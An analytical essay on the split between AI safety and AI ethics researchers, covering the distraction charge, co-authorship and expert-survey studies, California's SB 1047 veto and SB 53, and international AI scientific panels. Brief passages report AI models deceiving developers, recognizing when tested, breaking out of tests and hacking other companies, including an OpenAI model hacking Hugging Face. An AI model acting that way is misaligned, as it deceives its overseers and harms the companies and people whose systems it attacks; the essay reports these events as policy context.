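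Beck's concept of the feudalization of science describes this arrangement fairly well, because each community has its own patrons as well as its own causes. But money probably did not create the opinions, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about uncontrollable machines long before large grants were available, and Gebru gave up a well-paid position over her paper. Patrons have more influence over which opinions lead to jobs, institutes and advice to governments. Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship program, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

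### The charge that extinction talk distracts

The four writers had warned against distraction "with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and their charge has dominated the dispute since. More generally, the charge is that talk of extinction draws attention, money and political effort away from people AI already harms.

Beck observed something similar early in *Risk Society*, where he wrote that warnings compete and that people can defend one hazardous product by dramatizing the hazards of another. Alarm about the climate, for example, makes nuclear power look less dangerous. But he was thinking of interested parties who use one danger to play down another. He did not describe critics of the same technology dividing into rival research communities.

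Loi and colleagues argue that the fear of extinction suits AI companies because it threatens no one's profits. Business continues if AI remains controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. They also object to the arithmetic of longtermism. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would count as saving a million lives, more than almost any program to help people today. Anyone who accepts this calculation will put preventing extinction ahead of any present injustice, so Loi and colleagues conclude that real dialogue with people who reason this way is impossible.

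Their objection is a good one against anyone who relies on such sums, but many safety researchers don't need them. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is right, the expected toll among the roughly eight billion people now alive is over 800 million deaths, even without counting future generations. Critics who think his estimate is far too high have to dispute it directly, since rejecting longtermism doesn't answer it. Häggström, a mathematician who counts himself mainly on the safety side, wants to stop calling extinction a "long-term" issue because many forecasts of the time left before the decisive advances had shrunk from decades to years.

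Häggström looked for safety researchers who wanted ethics researchers to be quiet and found very few. Calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from the ethics community. This is some evidence of how the two sides treat each other, but the safety community has less reason to complain because it has more money and better access to governments.

Häggström also replies that attention need not be a fixed quantity. If fear of extinction makes more people interested in the effects of AI generally, some of the new interest may go to discrimination or privacy. He cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, who found that several indicators of the attention and resources given to AI ethics rose in the months after the pause letter. Häggström concedes that other events could explain the rise, and ChatGPT's popularity is an obvious candidate.

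Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyzed the charge that talk of extinction distracts from real harm. In one version, the talk produces hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. They note that critics would have to show that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise distracted people from real harm. They think the second claim is wrong, because ChatGPT more probably caused both the investment and the fear. They accept that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could distract from current harms. This is the most plausible part of the charge, but it concerns companies' behavior more than safety researchers' arguments.

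### Testing the charge on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style was the same across groups.

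Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Those who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. They did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. All groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

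One result pointed towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the chance differences that so many tests produce, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In June they repeated the measurement with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error makes a real drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

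*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, treats the experiments as settling the matter. It quotes Hoes calling extinction fears "sci-fi doom" in her own announcement, so she was not trying to help the safety researchers. But participants read five short items once and answered immediately, while the public has followed the subject for years. More importantly, the experiments concern individual opinions, and the critics' complaint is largely about institutions. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants, and a parliamentary committee has to choose between hearings, even if no voter's opinion changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts.

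### How rarely the two communities write together

Roytburg and Miller looked for the split in the researchers' publications. They used keyword lists to find those on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a language model to remove any that did not belong, which left 6,442. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as safety and those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics. Only 609, or 9.5 percent, matched both.

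They then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out people with a single paper. In 83.1 percent of the links, both researchers belonged to the same community. Distances were also greater between communities. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected through a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when they randomly shuffled the labels across the same network.

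The split is therefore real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate it in two respects. Their abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities to 5 percent of papers, but their results concern the best-connected 5 percent of authors, who lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the two. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. In most scientific networks a few prolific people connect everyone else, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

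The split is also overstated because many researchers are in the middle. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had matched keywords from both lists. Some may have used a word such as "transparency" only in passing, but it is hard to describe the field as two separate camps when half of the regular contributors do not fit clearly under either label. The feud that Aaronson described may mainly involve the best-known people on each side.

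### What 272 experts worry about

A large survey of experts also found few signs of two blocs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 people from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and held three rounds between September and November 2025.

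Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that they feared most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent, disinformation at 22.1 percent, and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6 percent each. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent on average, so even the most common choice received only about twice that share.

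The experts also estimated how severe each risk would be, but only in areas they knew. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Even with practical, affordable precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also risks that ethics researchers have long emphasized: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

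These numbers should be read with caution. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to institutions, so a financial disaster counted as well as mass killing. Many participants had volunteered, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues did not ask participants which community they belonged to, so the scattered answers could come from experts who share the concerns of both communities, or from two groups with different concerns whose votes were counted together.

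### Attempts to join the two agendas

Some researchers argue that AI's present harms can lead to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that today's systems can worsen other existential dangers through their effects on society and politics. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust the same sources of information may respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

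Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and questions the usual idea of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined it as a single decisive event in which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive type and adds an accumulative type, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. Manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of trust gradually weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed, even if no single harm is existential and no machine seeks power.

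On Kasirzadeh's account, a study of biased welfare software and a study of deceptive AI could both be research on existential risk. But it is hard to show where the thresholds for collapse lie. Societies have absorbed much injustice and disinformation without collapsing, and Kasirzadeh describes a possible mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is. The case for decisive existential risk has the same weakness, since nobody has observed that kind of catastrophe either.

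Loi and colleagues propose nearly the same idea in a critique of longtermism. They describe how human rights violations could erode democracy, which would undermine cooperation and leave society unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this scenario about as plausible as a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, and complain that longtermists neglect it. An ethics researcher could accept Kasirzadeh's argument and still be dissatisfied, because discrimination is wrong even if it never contributes to a collapse, and the accumulative view risks implying that it matters only as a cause of something larger.

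Campaigners have a more practical reason to combine the agendas. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have reason to talk about the harms that ethics researchers study.

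### Who signed the statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement than the pause letter. Its signatories wanted governments to ban work on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public firmly supported it. The introduction mentions possible extinction, economic obsolescence, and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity. The requirement of public support partly met the demand Gebru and her colleagues had made in 2023 that people outside the laboratories have a say.

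Prominent people from the safety side signed the statement against building superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* also names Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

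Ethics researchers are harder to find among the named signatories. The announcement includes Paolo Benanti, the pope's adviser on AI, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu, who has written about technology and inequality. None of the four writers of "Stochastic Parrots" appears in the announcement or the newsletter. These name only a few dozen signatories, so other ethics researchers may be among the rest, who numbered almost 65,000 by the end of October and later 134,015 by the institute's count. The coalition's breadth came mostly from other groups, including retired military officers, evangelical leaders, actors and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

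Cooperation has gone further among organizations than among researchers. The Future of Life Institute and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, both signed a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute that urges Congress to protect workers from AI. Labor unions and civil rights groups also signed. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped bring together conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups behind 34 principles for AI. Their themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), include avoiding the concentration of power and holding companies accountable. DAIR had demanded both in its reply three years earlier. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support such lists together because they agree that companies have too much power.

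### Growth on both sides

Beck expected criticism to create work for scientists, and both communities have grown. The number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to an estimate from within the safety community. Another count from that community found 9 safety papers at selective AI conferences in 2019 and 954 in 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and neighboring subjects is blurred, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase.

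Safety organizations and funders had supported only 150 of the 954 papers, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the circle that Open Philanthropy and similar funders had built. This is evidence against the view that funders alone created the field. Once hundreds of millions of people used language models, academics and companies had their own reasons to study why the models gave false or dangerous answers.

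The figures for AI ethics are less complete. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers that matched only ethics keywords between 2020 and 2025, slightly more than the 2,874 that matched only safety keywords. If safety researchers had taken resources from ethics researchers, there would probably be many more safety papers than ethics papers, at least by the end of the period. The totals do not rule out a loss to ethics research, which might have grown faster without the competition.

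Safety and ethics papers together made up about 6 percent of papers at the 12 conferences, three of which specialize in these subjects. Most of the rest were about the technology itself. AI's critics have gained conferences, grants and posts, much as critics of nuclear power in West Germany gained institutes and commissions, but the German nuclear industry shrank and finally closed, while the AI industry has expanded. Many safety researchers now work for the companies whose products they fear.

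## California's AI safety bills and the scientists on each side

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Many researchers who had been arguing about AI now had to say whether they supported a particular law. Prominent scientists campaigned for and against the bill, and politicians on each side quoted those who supported their position. Beck had compared the sciences to self-service shops for customers in need of arguments. California is a good test of this comparison because scientists remained involved after the bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, appointed scientists to advise him, and a year later signed a weaker law that drew on their report.

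### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a poorly supervised AI model, if the same act would be a crime for a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

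Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who told the authorities about dangers.

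If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A new nine-member state board would have approved changes to the computing threshold. Its members would have included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and none could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

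### The scientists' arguments

On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher, made the best-known case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would frighten people away from open models, which anyone can download and modify and which university researchers depend on. She also called the 100-million-dollar threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

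The next day Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum". The four, who included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, pointed out that companies would assess their own risks, would need no license, and would not be liable for every catastrophe regardless of fault. They conceded that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but thought the dangers were probable enough to justify tests and precautions and that some could arrive within years.

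Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that the shutdown rule applied only to models still under the developer's control, an exception meant for open models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank, also noted that amendments had limited key requirements in this way, and the final text includes this limit. On liability, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers would only have to take reasonable precautions against a few extreme harms, not predict every use.

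Li was therefore wrong about the kill switch, but her worry about open models had some basis. Under the bill, someone who cheaply retrained a downloaded model would not have become its developer. The company that released it would still have had to take reasonable care against dangerous modifications, even though it could no longer control the copies. A cautious company might have kept such a model closed. Bengio accepted this consequence for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

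Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI and education companies, objected to the principle of the bill. In TIME he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor, because the motor's maker can't know what customers will build. The comparison works well for deepfakes and fake product reviews, two of his own examples, but less well for weapons. Motors are easy to get, whereas a future model might supply expertise that would otherwise take years of training, and its developer can test for that before selling it.

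Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also opposed the bill and called the existential risk that motivated it an illusion spread by a few think tanks. He was continuing his earlier disagreement with Hinton and Bengio about extinction, whereas Li and Ng argued mostly from the effects of regulation. Scientists on the two sides could have agreed on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagreed about whether the bill would prevent one.

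### Employers, investors and donors

The bill's three best-known scientific critics all had commercial ties. Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised 230 million dollars, according to Fortune (2024), but the author note on her August article in the magazine did not mention it. *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, by Lovely, adds that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, was one of her backers. TIME listed Ng's companies under his article. LeCun worked for Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models for others to use and would have had to comply with the bill.

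These ties do not prove that the three were arguing on behalf of investors. World Labs had $230 million in total and was unlikely to spend $100 million on computing for one model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. LeCun had played down the danger of uncontrollable AI for years, and Ng had similar doubts. Companies may have hired or backed these scientists partly because of views the scientists already held.

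The supporters had less to gain commercially, but they had ties too. Hinton had left Google in 2023. Fortune disclosed under Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. Russell's research center at Berkeley opened in 2016 with a grant of more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The same donor supported the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety, and critics noted that compulsory audits could bring it business. He announced he would give up his shares.

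Employees did not always share their employers' opinions. OpenAI opposed the bill, but employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought companies could feasibly test whether their strongest models might cause severe harm. Anthropic judged the bill good on balance, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it, although both companies would have had to obey it.

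A legislator looking for an AI expert without such ties would have had trouble finding one. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 96 percent of the largest models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose sources they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

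These studies measure how common the ties are, but not how much they change anyone's conclusions. They support the part of Beck's feudalization thesis about where scientists gather. Philanthropists fund far fewer people, but the institutes they fund give legislators draft bills and witnesses. California's legislators therefore heard mainly from scientists whose work depended on AI companies, technology investors or donors who feared catastrophe.

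### How politicians and lobbyists used the names

The California Chamber of Commerce circulated Li's objections the day after her article appeared, under the headline *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. In mid-August eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill and sided with Li. Pelosi called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". According to Lovely, neither Pelosi nor the members who cited Li's article mentioned Li's company.

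Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* and counted "national AI leaders" among the opponents. On the other side, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited AI researchers of all time and mentioned a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have higher priority. Citations are a reasonable measure of someone's influence on AI research, but they are little help in judging whether annual audits would drive companies out of the state.

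Other opponents used the disagreement among researchers as an argument. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that researchers disagreed about its definitions, so evidence for such a restrictive law was lacking. They cited testimony by Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, who studies how AI systems fail people. They used the ethics community's criticism of AI safety to oppose a law regulating AI companies, although Bender had publicly called for regulating those companies the year before.

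The two also cited a statistical study of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to the study, some of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. This is weak support for the letter's conclusion. If abilities grow steadily, developers can foresee dangerous ones more easily, which makes a testing requirement more practical.

Beck noticed that clients could stop an unwelcome result by competently objecting to its method. Lofgren and Eshoo did nearly the same, and they didn't need to show that the models were safe.

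### The veto and the advisers

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said any solution had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also said it imposed strict standards on harmless uses. Wiener complained that the governor was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

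On the same day, Newsom chose Li to help lead the search for better rules, together with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former judge of the state's supreme court. Li's article had appeared less than two months earlier. Her stake in an AI company could have barred her from the board he had just blocked, if the company grew large enough for the bill to cover it. Newsom's choice of advisers is close to Beck's description of governments that decide a program in advance by choosing who advises them.

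The three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised wide consultation in their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. The final report had 23 authors, all from the leaders' institutions and 14 of them from Stanford. But the outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of catastrophe.

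Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They mainly recommended "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish how they test their models, employees who report dangers should have legal protection, outside researchers should be able to examine the models without fear of lawsuits, and a state system should collect reports of harm. Wiener's bill had included most of this in some form.

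They also took a broader view of evidence than the bill's opponents had. They wrote that governments need not wait until harm has occurred, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. Their account of AI's dangers relied on an international report led by Bengio. They added that the evidence had grown since the veto. An OpenAI model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists in a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Other models had shown signs of deceiving their developers or recognizing when they were being tested.

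Li did not mention weapons in her 2024 article. Ten months later she put her name to a report that treated the danger of AI-assisted weapons as serious and growing. The advisers Newsom had picked did not tell him that there was nothing to regulate.

### The law of 2025

In July 2025, Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In the Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law moved the state towards the principles in their report. The comparison below uses the text of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the summary in the National Law Review's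 *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ calculations and 100 million dollars in computing | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for firms with revenue above 500 million dollars |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or damage of at least 500 million dollars | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above 1 billion dollars |
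| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release, but a public report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | 1 million dollars per violation |

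The advisers' influence explains only part of this outcome. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on computing power alone. They had also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential model, but they accepted a revenue limit where the aim is to spare start-ups. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue limit, so a small developer of a powerful model has fewer duties.

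Outside audits also disappeared in the legislature. An Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version shows that the Assembly was still considering requiring audits from 2030. The experts had recommended making outside evaluation easier but not compulsory, and their report gave legislators no reason to drop the requirement altogether. Wiener said the following February that audits might return under the next governor, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the original veto to objections from the technology industry. Bargaining with companies probably explains the weaker terms better than the choice of advisers.

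The appointments gave Newsom a respectable way to sign in 2025 much of what he had refused in 2024, and they brought an opponent of the old bill to support the new one. They fit Beck's claim that governments can pick experts to suit them, but the experts did not simply repeat the arguments Newsom had used in his veto.

### Audits and the kill switch return

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether AI systems comply with state law, and they may not have interests that could impair their judgment. No company has to hire one, though an audit may help it in a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others had signed a letter supporting SB 813. The main scientific supporters of the 2024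 bill therefore backed a voluntary version of one of its rules.

Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some deadlines and convened another group of experts. The order raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside AI companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Li had made the kill switch her main example of what was wrong with SB 1047. In November the state published recommendations that included safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

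These steps followed a summer in which AI models broke out of tests and hacked other companies, and the order came ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these events influenced the governor more than any change in the balance among his scientific advisers.

### Does more science sharpen a dispute?

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, gave a reason to expect little from expert reports in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). He argued that nature is so complex that different disciplines can produce sound findings that support opposite policies. A molecular biologist may see a genetically modified crop as a precise improvement, while an ecologist sees a new organism released into the environment. More research gives each side more facts, and apparent uncertainty is often disagreement between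 competent sciences. Sarewitz concluded that people should argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue the goals they choose.

The 2024 dispute fits his account well. Researchers who study discrimination, catastrophic misuse or open software each had good reasons for their concerns, and politicians could choose among them. Lofgren and Eshoo used these differing concerns to argue for delay. Better data on what models can do could not have settled how much freedom for open research to give up for protection against a rare disaster.

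Later test results on virology and deception mostly pointed towards greater danger, and the governor and advisers who had opposed the first bill moved towards regulation. That shift fits less well with the idea that new findings always support both sides equally, because in that case more testing should not have changed their positions.

Yet the agreement on SB 53 also supports Sarewitz's remedy. A company can publish its safety plan and report accidents whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million, so legislators did not have to decide which scientists were right about the risk. They left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have required someone to decide how much danger is unreasonable. Developers would have made that judgment first, and courts would have made it if the attorney general sued.

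## International scientific panels on AI

California's governor responded to disagreement among scientists by appointing a group to write a single report. Governments have taken the same approach internationally since November 2023, when countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a shared assessment of AI's abilities and dangers, which became the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 the United Nations created its own scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, although he had publicly taken sides in the debates over AI extinction risk and SB 1047. If these bodies can get scientists to give governments a shared view, and governments accept it, Beck was wrong about the demonopolization of science.

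### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how governments advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* without controlling its text. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. A team of over 30 writers, led by Bengio, decides how to respond to the comments. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also review the text. No government or company can veto a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

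The contributors include people who contradict each other elsewhere. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who doubts predictions of catastrophe, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative type of existential risk, is one of the writers. The most outspoken critics of extinction talk, Yann LeCun and the four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", are not among the named writers, senior advisers or reviewers.

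The countries that nominated experts for the International AI Safety Report include China, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, nominated someone for the first edition, in January 2025, but not for the second, in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed to TIME that the American government had declined to back the second edition. Nominating an expert does not mean a country endorses the findings, since a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government, any contributor or Bengio himself.

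Bengio's team also narrowed the report's scope. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They explain that these risks are the most uncertain and that the UN panel covers broader concerns. This division of labor is sensible, but it removes most of the subjects that matter to AI ethics researchers from the report and keeps those that matter to AI safety researchers.

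### How the writers word disagreement

In the foreword to an interim version of the report, which the UK government published in 2024, Bengio promised to treat disagreement among experts with "intellectual honesty". Computer Weekly led with the disagreement in its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

The passage on loss of control in the 2026 edition is a good example of the method. It states that experts disagree about how likely and how severe loss of control would be. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The 2026 edition concludes that loss of control is a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". It cites works for both positions but does not estimate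 how many experts hold each, so a reader can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one side is a small minority. Surveys of researchers offer some evidence on this, though weaknesses in their wording limit it.

They are just as careful about the pace of progress, calling it "plausible" that by 2030 it will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Almost any outcome would be consistent with this. The passage fits Beck's distinction between what could happen and what will. A minister can plan for all three possibilities but can't use the passage to decide how much to spend on each.

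The report is more definite about the present, and those statements became outdated fastest. In February it stated that AI agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and that current systems posed no immediate risk of it. Five months later an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. The hack does not refute the report, which defines loss of control as a state from which recovery is extremely costly or impossible, but it shows how quickly a yearly assessment may go out of date.

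### How the United Nations chose its panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution provided for 40 members serving in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, and UN bodies reviewed them before the Secretary-General proposed a list.

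The consensus ended on 13 February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's proposed members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel had published nothing yet, so the objection was to the institution itself.

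The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Some members work for technology companies, including Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. They serve in a personal capacity, but that does not remove their employers' interests. Two members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies are not fully independent checks on each other.

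Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that governments want assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks scientific panels lose authority when they do too little to meet either demand.

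### The minimum that 40 people could agree on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after about six weeks of writing. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa said that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what remained was the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The report's disclaimer makes a slightly weaker claim, referring to a "broad consensus" and adding that no member has to endorse every point.

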